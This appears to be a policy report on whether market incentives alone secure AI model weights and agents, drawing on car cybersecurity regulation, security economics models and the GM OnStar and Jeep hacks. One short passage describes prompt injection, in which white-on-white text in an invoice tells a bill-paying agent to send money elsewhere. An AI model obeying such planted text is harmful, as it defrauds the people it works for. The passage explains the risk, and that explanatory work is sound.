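# Will Market Incentives Alone Secure AI Model Weights and AI Agents? The Evidence from Car Cybersecurity

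## What is the claim, and why test it on cars?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, and whatever they control, from people who would misuse them. It costs money, and the companies that make and run the products make most of the decisions about how much to spend. A government can leave those decisions to the companies or impose a mandate, which is a legal duty to meet a security requirement before or while selling or operating a product. Governments now face that choice for artificial intelligence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. The report found that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

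A common argument against security mandates is that companies already have enough reason to protect what they sell. Customers leave after a breach, thieves take assets the company values, and insurers and investors ask difficult questions about security. Market incentives are the reasons like these that would exist without any legal rule on security. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, also makes insecurity expensive, but it does not count as a market incentive here because the law imposes it.

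### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that market incentives alone produce adequate security. A backed version is that they do so once courts make firms pay for harm, insurers price the risk and buyers can find out how secure a product is. The limited version is that incentives are enough for most firms, but that the most careless firms and the most serious risks require a mandate. Someone who believes the strong version would pass no law, while someone who believes the limited version has to decide which firms and risks a mandate should cover.

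People who hold a milder view are easily mistaken for supporters of the strong version. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 32 carmakers, parts suppliers, security firms and independent experts for its report *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016). Half of them doubted that "static" or "prescriptive" government standards would work, because threats change and a fixed rule soon goes out of date. Someone who objects to that kind of rule could still want a flexible duty, or a regulator with the power to step in.

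Peter Simshauser, chief counsel of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), comes nearer to the strong version. In his *Auto-ISAC Cybersecurity Summit Keynote*, which appears to date from autumn 2025, he credited the industry's own work for the absence of major incidents and told carmakers that security was vital to their brands. But NHTSA can seek recalls, so he is describing a form of the backed version. The agency's older New Car Assessment Program takes a similar approach. It publishes comparative information on crash protection to encourage, as GAO describes it, market forces that push makers towards safer cars.

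On the other side, 13 of GAO's 32 interviewees thought voluntary industry standards alone would not be enough and that some government standards and federal oversight would have to follow. One expert wanted a body to check carmakers' compliance. That goes further than the limited version, since such a body would oversee every carmaker, not just the laggards. GAO warned that its interviews do not represent the wider industry, so the numbers show that serious people disagreed but are weak evidence of how common each view was.

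### What counts as adequate

Security is adequate when another dollar of protection would save less than a dollar of total expected loss. "Total" includes losses to the company, its customers and strangers, such as a driver hit by a hacked car. "Expected" means that each loss is weighted by its probability.

A company can make more money by providing less than adequate security. One supplier told GAO that a computer chip for a car can cost from 50 cents to 5 dollars, depending on the protections in it. A maker of a million cars would therefore pay $4.5 million more for the best chip than for the cheapest. Suppose (the remaining figures are invented) that the better chip lowers the chance of a serious attack by one percentage point, and that such an attack would cost $1 billion in total, of which the maker would bear $200 million. The better chip then prevents an average of $10 million in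 losses, which justifies its extra cost, but only $2 million of that saving goes to the maker, so the cheap chip is more profitable. If the maker stood to lose $500 million, its average saving would rise to $5 million and the better chip would be more profitable too. This is roughly the hope behind liability.

A car can also have adequate security and still contain many flaws. It can have up to 100 million lines of software, and at some point looking for the next mistake costs more than the mistake would. This standard is sensible but hard to apply. GAO's interviewees said that the industry had no widely accepted measure of cybersecurity performance, and one thought that testing every line of a car's code would take several months. Nobody can tell from inspecting a car whether its maker spent the right amount on security, so this report must rely on indirect evidence about what makers did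 about flaws they knew of, what attackers managed to do, and whether anything changed in places where the law changed.

### What AI firms have to protect

A trained AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces through expensive computation on large amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. If an engineer copied the file from an AI company's servers and sold it, the buyer could run the model on rented machines, where the company cannot monitor its use, and retrain it until it stopped refusing dangerous requests. The company would still have its own copy and might not notice the theft. A carmaker can recall its cars, but an AI company has no comparable way to retrieve a copied file.

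An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it do things such as run code, send messages or spend money. A small business might use one to pay its bills. A fraudster could then email the business an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent to send the money to a different account. If the agent follows that instruction, the fraud succeeds. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

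The agent deployment includes the agent and the accounts, permissions, tools and data it can reach in use. It can fail even when the model behaves correctly. If the same business gives its bill-paying agent a login that also opens the payroll, and somebody leaves the password in a shared folder, a thief can collect every employee's bank details without fooling the model. Here the business that set up the agent made the mistake. In the invoice case, the model's developer might have been able to prevent the loss, but the business lost the money.

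### Why cars are a fair test

A modern car contains a network of small computers that control the brakes, engine and steering. They exchange messages over an internal wiring system called the controller area network. The dashboard and navigation units connect to the outside through cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so an attacker who breaks in through them can try to reach the internal network and send the brakes a false command. Two researchers did this to a Jeep Cherokee in July 2015. They entered through the Jeep's Uconnect system, moved to the internal network, and could disable the brakes and cut the engine from more than a mile away (Hegyi and Erdődi, *Connected and Exposed*, 2025). Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

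Cars resemble AI partly in how such a flaw spreads. Every car that runs the same software has the same flaw, so an attacker who finds it once can use it against a whole fleet. For this reason, 23 of GAO's 32 interviewees thought wireless attacks posed the largest risk to passengers, although in early 2016 nobody had yet reported one outside research.

Buyers also cannot see how secure the product is. Simshauser remarked, as praise for the engineers, that the average driver gives no thought to cybersecurity. This is a problem for the strong version of the claim, because customers who never think about security will not pay extra for it or switch brands to get it, at least until something goes wrong. GAO's interviewees similarly said that carmakers can charge for connectivity and convenience but may not be able to pass on the cost of protecting them.

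GAO cites a 2014 estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that security would add 3 to 5 percent to the cost of each vehicle. Thirteen interviewees named cost as a challenge, and some pointed to thin profit margins. GAO gives a margin only for dealers, 2.2 percent before tax in 2014, which is a loose guide to the makers' own finances. Several interviewees linked the industry's continued reliance on old designs with known weaknesses to the upfront cost of redesigning a car's internal network. Time was also an obstacle, because makers design a vehicle about five years before it leaves the assembly line, so the protections in a 2015 car reflected the threats of 2010. AI companies can change their products much faster, so the car record may understate what they could do if they wanted to.

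Cars are most useful as a test because governments took different approaches to their cybersecurity. The United States relied on voluntary practice, while many other countries adopted UN R155, a United Nations regulation that requires carmakers to have a certified cybersecurity management system before they can sell a new model. Cars are also an easier case for market incentives in one respect, because a hacked car often endangers its buyer or the buyer's family, while the victims of a stolen AI model may never have dealt with its developer.

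### What American law asks of carmakers

NHTSA writes the federal safety standards for cars, and carmakers certify their own compliance. The agency tests vehicles after they go on sale rather than approving models beforehand. None of its standards sets a general requirement for cybersecurity. Instead, the agency publishes voluntary guidance, which carmakers can ignore without breaking the law. It first issued this guidance in 2016. The 2022 update drew on a draft international engineering standard and the industry's own best-practice papers. Automotive Fleet reported the agency's view that these voluntary practices gave carmakers "a solid foundation".

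In 2012, Congress told NHTSA to examine whether electronic systems in cars needed safety standards. Three years later, officials estimated that a final decision was still another three years away, partly because they wanted to see research results and understand what voluntary standards could achieve. They had some reason for caution. Federal rules require every car to have a diagnostic port so that garages can test emissions. Many of the people GAO interviewed regarded that port as one of the main ways in for an attacker, and several carmakers said the law limited how far they could lock it. No binding standard followed, and in 2025 Hegyi and Erdődi still classed the American guidance as voluntary.

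NHTSA's main leverage over carmakers is the recall. When a vehicle has a safety defect, its maker must notify the owners and repair it free of charge, and the agency can press a reluctant company to act. Whether a software vulnerability counts as a safety defect has been disputed. NHTSA asked Fiat Chrysler to recall the Jeeps because remote control of a car raises the risk of a crash. The company complied but insisted that "no safety defect had been found". Yet the agency had not requested a recall in 2011, when researchers took control of a General Motors car through similar weaknesses. Officials told GAO that staff had since changed and that they could not say why there had been no request. They added that the Jeep researchers planned to publish more detail, which other attackers could have copied. In 2015, a carmaker therefore had little basis for estimating what a vulnerability would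 cost it.

The industry founded the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or Auto-ISAC, in 2015 with NHTSA's encouragement. Members use it to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, anonymously if they wish. It began with only carmakers and, by Simshauser's count, has grown to more than 80 companies. A competitor's warning can help a firm that wants to fix its cars, but Auto-ISAC can do much less about a firm that would rather not spend the money.

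Several bills would have gone further. In 2015 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Security and Privacy in Your Car (SPY Car) Act, which would have directed NHTSA to write binding cybersecurity standards and required a security label on new cars. They reintroduced it in later sessions, but Congress never passed it. A 2017 bill on self-driving cars, which would have required a written cybersecurity plan, passed the House but stalled in the Senate.

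Its namesake, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), again covers only vehicles that can drive themselves for at least part of a trip. Their makers would need a written policy on detecting and responding to attacks, and processes for finding and reducing foreseeable risks, but the bill sets no required level of protection. A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). A broader vehicle-safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, cleared its full committee 48 to 1, as Fleet Maintenance reported. The contents list in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) has no entry for a general cybersecurity standard. The committee planned to fold that bill into a long-term highway bill, but Congress had still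 not passed the highway bill when Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, urged members to abandon it.

The car-security measure closest to passage in early December 2026 is the Connected Vehicle Security Act, on which negotiators from both chambers announced a deal on 3 December. It would prohibit connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP in *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) that the House text also names Russia, Iran and North Korea, and that a vote could come in the week of 7 December. A narrower Commerce Department rule on Chinese and Russian technology has been in force since March 2025. Both mandates address a real worry about remote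 access by foreign governments, but they regulate where a car's technology comes from, so a badly secured car from a maker with no links to those countries would satisfy them.

Even a law that ordered NHTSA to write a cybersecurity standard might not produce one soon. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress instructed the agency to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and that by 2022 it had finished six, all late. The agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 by January 2026. A fair comparison of markets with mandates would take into account what agencies actually deliver.

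American carmakers do not operate in a pure market. One that neglects security may have to pay for a recall, and injured owners can sue. If American cars turn out to be well protected, the recall power or the courts may be as responsible as customers, so the result would do little to support the strong version. Poor protection would be more informative, because it would count against the strong version and, to some extent, the backed version too. The legal pressure is also uneven, because recalls deal with safety and some weaknesses do not necessarily endanger anyone on the road. Simshauser gave the example of weaknesses in electronic keys, which trouble owners and insurers and hurt a brand. American carmakers are therefore closer to facing market incentives alone on theft than on hacked brakes.

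## When does economic theory expect firms to protect enough?

A carmaker choosing between a cheap chip and a better one has only two options, but most security budgets can be any size, so a firm has to decide how much to spend. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works out how much a firm would spend if it knew its risks and cared only about its own expected costs. Managers seldom know their risks that well. The result still matters because, if even a perfectly informed firm would protect too little, better management will not solve the problem.

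### How much will a firm spend to protect itself?

Suppose a firm holds a database that attackers want. If it spends nothing more on security, an attack will succeed with probability v and cost the firm L. (Gordon and Loeb fold the chance that anyone attacks into L. It is simpler here to assume that someone certainly will.) The firm can spend an amount z to make a breach less likely, and each dollar achieves less than the one before. In one of the paper's two standard formulas, the probability of a breach after spending z is

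v / (az + 1)^b

where a and b describe how well security spending works. The firm's total expected cost is what it spends plus the expected loss that remains:

z + vL / (az + 1)^b

It should stop when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when

abvL / (az + 1)^(b + 1) = 1

Solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

z = [(abvL)^(1/(b + 1)) − 1] / a

If abvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar is not worth spending.

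In an invented example, v is 0.5, a and b are both 1, and all sums are in millions of dollars. The formula becomes z = √(0.5L) − 1. If a breach would cost 100, the firm spends 6.07, and the probability of a breach falls from 50 percent to 7.1 percent. About one attack in fourteen still succeeds even though the firm has made no mistake, so a breach is weak evidence that a firm was careless.

The firm in this example spends only 12 percent of its initial expected loss of 50. Gordon and Loeb proved that, under their two standard formulas, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the initial expected loss. When b is 1, the maximum is 25 percent.

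The reason is easiest to see in their other formula, v^(az + 1), under which every extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. If k is that rate, the best spending is ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss vL, this equals ln(w)/w, where w = kvL, which peaks at 1/e. The share is lower when little is at stake, because security barely pays for itself, and when a great deal is at stake, because a comparatively modest sum already removes most of the risk.

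This second formula also implies that a sensible firm may spend nothing to protect its most exposed assets, because protecting them is so expensive. In one of the paper's examples, where the potential loss is $400,000, the firm spends nothing if the asset's vulnerability is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent.

The 37 percent figure has become a popular rule of thumb, but it depends on the shape of the formula. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) shows that when a firm can eliminate a threat completely for a fixed sum, the best spending can reach 50 percent of the expected loss, or almost 100 percent if one technical condition is relaxed. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) acknowledges such exceptions but notes that two mathematicians had extended the rule to many other formulas. Nobody has established which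 formula describes a car or a data centre, so a regulator cannot use the rule to judge whether a particular firm spends enough.

### What if other people bear part of the loss?

The 2002 model includes only the firm's own losses and leaves out externalities, the part of a loss that falls on people outside the firm and its customers. Suppose the breach in the example costs the firm 100 but costs 1,000 in total. With L set to 1,000, the same formula gives optimal spending of 21.4, which would cut the probability of a breach to 2.2 percent. The firm still spends only 6.07, for the same reason that the cheap chip was more profitable for the carmaker.

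The firm's choice costs society 76.8 on average, made up of 6.07 in spending and a 7.1 percent chance of losing 1,000. The social optimum costs 43.7. By spending less than the optimum, the firm saves 15.3 but adds 48.4 to society's expected losses. The table also includes two intermediate cases, in which courts or contracts make the firm bear more of the damage.

| Part of the 1,000 loss that the firm bears | Firm's spending | Probability of a breach | Total expected cost to society |
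|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.07 | 7.1% | 76.8 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 5.0% | 59.0 |
| 500 | 14.8 | 3.2% | 46.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 2.2% | 43.7 |

Making the firm bear half the loss achieves about nine-tenths of the possible improvement. This is encouraging for the backed version of the market claim, because liability could achieve most of its benefit even if victims recovered far less than they lost. The exact fraction depends on the invented numbers, but small departures from an optimum generally reduce the benefit only slightly.

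Gordon and Loeb later added externalities to the model with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou. Their article, *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, is part of the University of Maryland's report *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). They found that the 37 percent ceiling still holds if it applies to the total expected loss, including outsiders' losses. In the example, that puts the ceiling at 184, more than eight times the best amount. The extension shows clearly why firms underinvest, but the ceiling is too loose to help much in setting a budget.

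Gordon and Loeb also wrote that they did not intend their model for national assets or for cases where "a loss could be catastrophic". They assumed that a firm treats a small chance of a large loss like a sure loss of the same average size. That assumption is unrealistic when the large loss would ruin the firm. Applying the formula to the theft of a dangerous AI model therefore goes beyond its intended use.

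### How much of a breach's cost do firms actually bear?

Sasha Romanosky examined more than 12,000 incidents in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016). The typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of its annual revenue. That was roughly what such a firm spent on computer security in a year, so many firms had little financial reason to do much more. These figures leave out what customers and strangers lost, so a low cost to the firm might mean that others bore the losses, or that the typical breach did little harm to anyone.

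Investors can add to the pressure if they find out about an attack. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), compared attacks that firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and about 3.6 percent for the withheld ones. Shareholders evidently care about serious breaches, but managers seem to have withheld some of the worst.

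In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) used legal cases to make rough estimates of the losses to outsiders and of how much of those losses courts make the firm pay. Court records miss victims who never learn which company exposed their data.

Cash machines are a more direct comparison. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares banks under different rules on disputed withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there became careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to act. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

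The countries surely differed in other ways too, so this was not a clean experiment. Still, the comparison suggests the size of a security budget can be a poor guide to how well a firm protects people. It also supports the backed version of the claim better than the strong one, because a legal rule gave American banks their motive.

### Why don't customers pay for better security?

Customers could give firms more reason to invest in security by paying more for secure products, but only if they can tell which products are secure. Economists call it information asymmetry when the seller knows a product's quality and the buyer does not. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this can drive good products out of the market, because buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't verify.

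Akerlof used second-hand cars as the example. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each car is worth its quality to its owner, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay 1. At a lower price, the owners of the best remaining cars stop selling, and the average car on offer is again worth less to a buyer than the price. No car sells at any price, although each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

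Anderson applied this reasoning to security, arguing that the maker of a well-protected product cannot charge more for it and so has to cut costs to compete. Pressure to release quickly makes this worse in markets where the first firm to attract many users tends to keep them. Anderson considered it perfectly rational for a company in such a market to think "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

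An independent test might solve the problem, but the result depends on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated products that it would rely on. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid the laboratory, which encouraged them to look for the one that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and had not seen the scheme work satisfactorily in any of them.

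Markets can also produce their own remedies when buyers cannot judge quality. Akerlof noted that a merchant who can judge quality and guarantee it can profit from doing so. A strong brand or a warranty can also reassure buyers. A carmaker with a reputation to lose may therefore protect its customers even if none of them understands the software.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputed Anderson's diagnosis, arguing that sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers. It cited a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how much it spent or how many incidents it had suffered. If this is right, a law requiring companies to disclose their level of security would achieve little until someone found a way to measure it. GAO's interviewees described the same lack of an accepted measure in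 the car industry.

### What if one firm's security depends on another's?

A firm can also lose the incentive to protect itself when other firms' weak security leaves it exposed. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) makes this argument with airline baggage as its main example. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

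In another example with invented numbers, two companies have connected computer networks. Each can be breached at most once, at a cost of 100. Without protection, each has a 40 percent chance of a direct breach. If the other company is unprotected, there is also a 30 percent chance that an intruder gets in through the connection. Full protection against direct attacks costs 32.

If the neighbour has protected itself, it is worth a company paying 32 for protection to avoid an expected loss of 40. If the neighbour has not, a company that protects itself pays 32 and still faces an expected loss of 30, for a total of 62, compared with 58 if it does nothing. Each company therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. They can end up paying 32 each for protection or losing 58 each without it, and if both are unprotected, neither can reach the better outcome by acting alone.

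This kind of problem does not always need a permanent mandate. A large customer, an industry body or a temporary rule might get enough firms to act that the rest find it worthwhile to follow. In an interview with Smith Brain Trust (2022), Gordon described a similar effect after the breach at the retailer Target, when other companies had to follow the move to payment cards with chips.

Sometimes a firm or person leaves the work to others. In 2000, the economist Hal Varian noticed that attackers were using thousands of home computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. According to Anderson, Varian argued that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves but would hardly spend $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed making the operators of the networks where the traffic originated pay for the damage, since they could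 pressure their users or provide the software themselves.

Varian later distinguished several kinds of shared security in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). When security depends on everyone's combined effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, and the others rely on it. When it depends on the weakest link, the party with the least to gain sets the level for everyone. A car contains parts from many suppliers, so a supplier with little at stake can undo much of the protection a careful carmaker has paid for.

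Protection can make other people less safe. Farrow and Szanton extended the Gordon-Loeb model to include attacks that are diverted from one target to another. A thief who sees an alarm may take the next car, whereas a hidden tracking device such as LoJack can discourage theft more widely. Private incentives may therefore produce too much of the protection that diverts attacks and too little of the kind that discourages them overall.

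### When is liability not enough?

In principle, making firms pay for the harm they cause would address many of these problems. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell compared this approach, known as liability, with direct regulation. One of his arguments for liability is that firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them. Another is that courts only have to deal with cases in which harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. His arguments for regulation are that some firms cannot pay for all the harm they might cause and some will never be sued.

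The earlier example shows how much the last two can weaken liability. Suppose the law makes the firm responsible for the full 1,000, but it owns assets worth only 200. A court can take no more than that, so the firm spends 9.0, and the expected cost to society is 59.0. If the firm also has a 50 percent chance of escaping a lawsuit, its expected bill falls to 100. It then spends 6.07, the same as if the law had made it responsible for only a tenth of the damage.

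Compulsory insurance can help with the first problem if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and adjusts the premium to match. It helps less when the possible damage exceeds what any insurer will cover. The second problem is severe in cybersecurity, where a victim of identity theft may not know which of several breached companies leaked the data.

Shavell saw a role for both minimum standards and liability. A standard can make firms with little to lose in court take some precautions, while liability gives other firms a reason to do more than the standard requires. This view is close to the limited version of the market claim.

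### Could mandates make security worse?

Even when a market underinvests, a regulator may not do better. Israel Kirzner, an Austrian-school economist, gave general reasons for this doubt in *Discovery and the Capitalist Process* (1985). He saw a market mainly as a way of discovering things. Someone notices a cheaper or better method and profits from it, and others copy it. Regulators have no prices to tell them what a protection is worth, and they earn nothing by finding a better one. They may therefore fail to discover good solutions, stop others from trying them, and lead firms to put their ingenuity into dealing with the rules instead of solving the underlying problem.

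Economists who apply this argument to cybersecurity can cite password rules as evidence. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley compared the rules of 75 organisations in *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (2010). Companies such as Amazon and PayPal accepted much weaker passwords than government websites did, although they had more accounts and money to protect. The companies lost business when customers could not log in, so they relied on fraud detection and on locking accounts after repeated wrong guesses. Government agencies had less reason to care about the inconvenience, and their stricter rules added little security.

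A demanding standard can also make products so expensive that buyers avoid them. Products that met the Orange Book's requirements cost so much that many government agencies bought cheaper, less secure ones. Anderson praised the scheme's incentives, but it failed partly because its designers misjudged what buyers would pay.

The evidence from American healthcare is more mixed. The industry has detailed federal rules on the security of patient data, yet it has reported more breaches than other industries. That comparison is weak evidence against the rules, because medical records fetch a high price on the black market and healthcare providers have stricter reporting duties. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2013) provide stronger evidence. They studied 250 healthcare organisations and found no relation between self-reported compliance and the number of breaches suffered. However, organisations may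 overstate their compliance.

Mandates also have drawbacks unrelated to security. After the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, the number of new apps in Google's store fell by nearly half and about a third of existing apps disappeared, according to Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022). Some of those apps may have had little value. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over many customers, which gives them a reason to lobby for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

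Rules can distort security spending even when they promote something useful. Many American states excuse a company from reporting a breach if the stolen data was encrypted. Companies responded by investing heavily in encryption, possibly at the expense of measures that keep intruders out.

The Gordon-Loeb example can account for this criticism. Suppose a regulator makes the firm spend the socially ideal 21.4, but on measures only a quarter as effective as those the firm would have chosen. The firm then adds just 0.7 of its own money, which brings the probability of a breach down to 7.1 percent, the same level it would choose without the mandate. The average cost to society is 92.8, compared with 76.8 without the mandate. If the required measures are as effective as the firm's own, the regulator can demand up to about 69.7, more than three times the ideal amount, and still improve on the firm's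 choice. In this example at least, regulators should worry more about choosing ineffective measures than about requiring too much spending.

This makes Kirzner's argument strongest against detailed technical rules in a field that changes quickly. It is weaker against liability and general duties, which leave the method to the firm. Critics reply that a firm may hesitate to invest if it cannot predict how a regulator will interpret a vague duty. For example, a 2018 California law requires "reasonable security" for connected devices but barely defines the term.

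A more basic limit of the argument is that entrepreneurs look for things somebody will pay for. They have developed better ways to distribute software patches and share information about vulnerabilities because software companies and their customers wanted them. But nobody earns a profit by protecting a stranger who is not a customer and cannot sue. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect entrepreneurs to discover better protections where poor security harms the firm or its buyers, but much less reason where it harms outsiders.

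### Does competition make AI firms safer?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. For example, competing travel agencies might use the same model to run their customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency, not the provider, suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine.

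The provider first decides how much to spend to make its model safer, for instance by collecting more training data. It then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms decide how much safety training to add for their own purposes, then compete for customers. The cost of accidents falls as spending rises, following the same kind of formula Gordon and Loeb used.

Tsoy found that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales add to the firm's profit but add little to the industry's, because its rivals lose them.

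Firms can invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit and still invest too little for firms and consumers combined. Suppose four firms sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and spending has the same diminishing returns as in the earlier example. For every 100 units of safety investment that would maximise industry profit, the firms choose about 141, while 150 would maximise the combined benefit to firms and consumers. With more firms or closer substitutes, competition can push investment above the level that maximises this combined benefit.

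Even this benchmark leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Tsoy added it in an appendix and found that including it usually raises the best level of safety investment if training can prevent most of the harm. If much of the harm is unavoidable, including it can lower that level, because safer products are cheaper, so more of them are sold and they cause more accidents in total.

The provider is more likely to underinvest. A safer model benefits every firm that uses it, but the provider receives only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more safety, but each bargains separately. Fiercer competition can reduce investment further by shrinking the profits that everyone uses to pay for safety.

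In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises safety investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Moving some of the existing liability from the firms to the provider does not change safety, because the provider raises its fees by the same amount. Adding new liability can increase safety investment, but it also reduces the profits available to pay for that investment.

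These results concern ordinary errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice. Tsoy excluded catastrophic risks, and the model does not include theft of the weights or attackers taking over an agent. It also assumes that accidents cost firms money, through damage to their reputation or regulatory penalties. If customers never notice poor security and the law does not punish it, firms lose this reason to compete on safety.

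### What should the evidence show if markets work?

The theory leads to three conditions that the records of carmakers and AI firms can help to test:

- The firm bears much of the loss. If this matters, companies should act sooner on flaws that threaten their own money or their paying customers than on those that mainly endanger strangers.
- Buyers, or someone acting for them, can judge the quality of security. Protection should improve after insurers, large customers or independent testers begin to compare products, even if no law requires it.
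- The firm can undo the harm or pay for it. A company can repair a faulty car or compensate its owner, but neither reputation nor liability gives it a full incentive to prevent damage that is permanent or exceeds everything it owns.

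## How quickly did car makers fix flaws that let hackers take control?

If customer pressure and reputation push firms to fix any flaw quickly, they should push car makers to fix one that lets a stranger control a car's brakes. The people in danger are mostly the maker's own customers, and the maker can still repair the car before anyone gets hurt. General Motors learned of such a flaw in 2010 and Fiat Chrysler in 2014, and both cases are documented well enough to show what the company did next.

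### General Motors and the OnStar flaw

In spring 2010, researchers from the University of California, San Diego and the University of Washington warned General Motors (GM) that they could take over one of its cars remotely, as Cluley recounted in *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (2015). They also told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), according to SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw*.

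The researchers could take over a GM car by phoning OnStar, the built-in computer that connects the car to the company's services, and playing it an audio file. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego group, said, "you play this song to it, and the car's taken over." Techdirt's *It Only Took GM Five Years To Patch Dangerous Vulnerability* quotes an account of how the attack worked. The mobile network carried voice more reliably than data, so the OnStar computer would open a connection with any machine that phoned it and played the right series of tones, like an old modem. Karl Koscher, one of the researchers, worked out the format of the tones and made an audio file that sent the computer more data than it had room for. The excess spilled into other parts of its memory and gave the caller control of the computer, from which the team could reach the car's internal network.

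The test car was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, but millions of GM vehicles were vulnerable to the same attack. UW CSE, the University of Washington's computer science department, reported that an attacker could track a car, slam on its brakes at high speed or disable them. Only the steering was beyond the attacker's control. Earlier demonstrations had required physical access to the car, which made them easy to dismiss. To settle whether attackers still needed such access, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues published their work on remote attacks in 2011, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. The team did not publicly name the car, and covered its name with masking tape for demonstrations.

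As a partial fix in 2011, GM and Verizon, which ran the mobile network, tried to stop OnStar computers from connecting to anything except GM's own servers, but the block failed, according to Softpedia. Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* dates the complete fix to late 2014, while Softpedia dates it to early 2015, when GM sent new software to the cars over the air.

The researchers themselves defended GM. Savage said carmakers "just didn't have the capabilities we take for granted" in ordinary computing. Microsoft and Google could fix a flaw within weeks, and sometimes hours, because they had people to handle a report and a way to send new software. According to Business Insider, GM's security chief later acknowledged that the company had no such arrangement in 2010. UW CSE also blamed the industry's lack of preparation and said the attack was far ahead of its time.

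This defence of GM is good for 2010 but weaker for each year after. Cars are designed years before they are sold, so the engineers who planned the Impala's electronics had probably never heard of a remote attack. But GM eventually sent the fix to those same cars remotely, so their hardware did not prevent it. GM lacked the staff and a method, and it could presumably have paid for both sooner, though perhaps not much sooner if the method was hard to find.

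GM also had little outside pressure to hurry. Chevrolet sold more than 150,000 Impalas of that model year, yet Fox News found no recall or service bulletin for the flaw. When its reporters first asked, a GM spokeswoman said the company had found a solution but would not confirm whether it was in use. Keeping the car's name quiet protected drivers from copycats, but it also kept buyers from avoiding the car and investors from asking about it. The strong version of the market claim relies on outsiders like these to punish bad security, and they did not know which car had the flaw. NHTSA knew but did not ask for a recall. Koscher later concluded from the delay that researchers should go public.

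### Fiat Chrysler and the Jeep

The Jeep case is better documented, because Fiat Chrysler's American company had to file a chronology with NHTSA. According to FCA US (2015), an outside firm's test in January 2014 identified the weakness in two of the company's Uconnect radios. The radios had a communications port that was left open by mistake, and they accepted commands on it from anyone. Their firewall, which should have blocked unwanted connections, let outside devices through by default.

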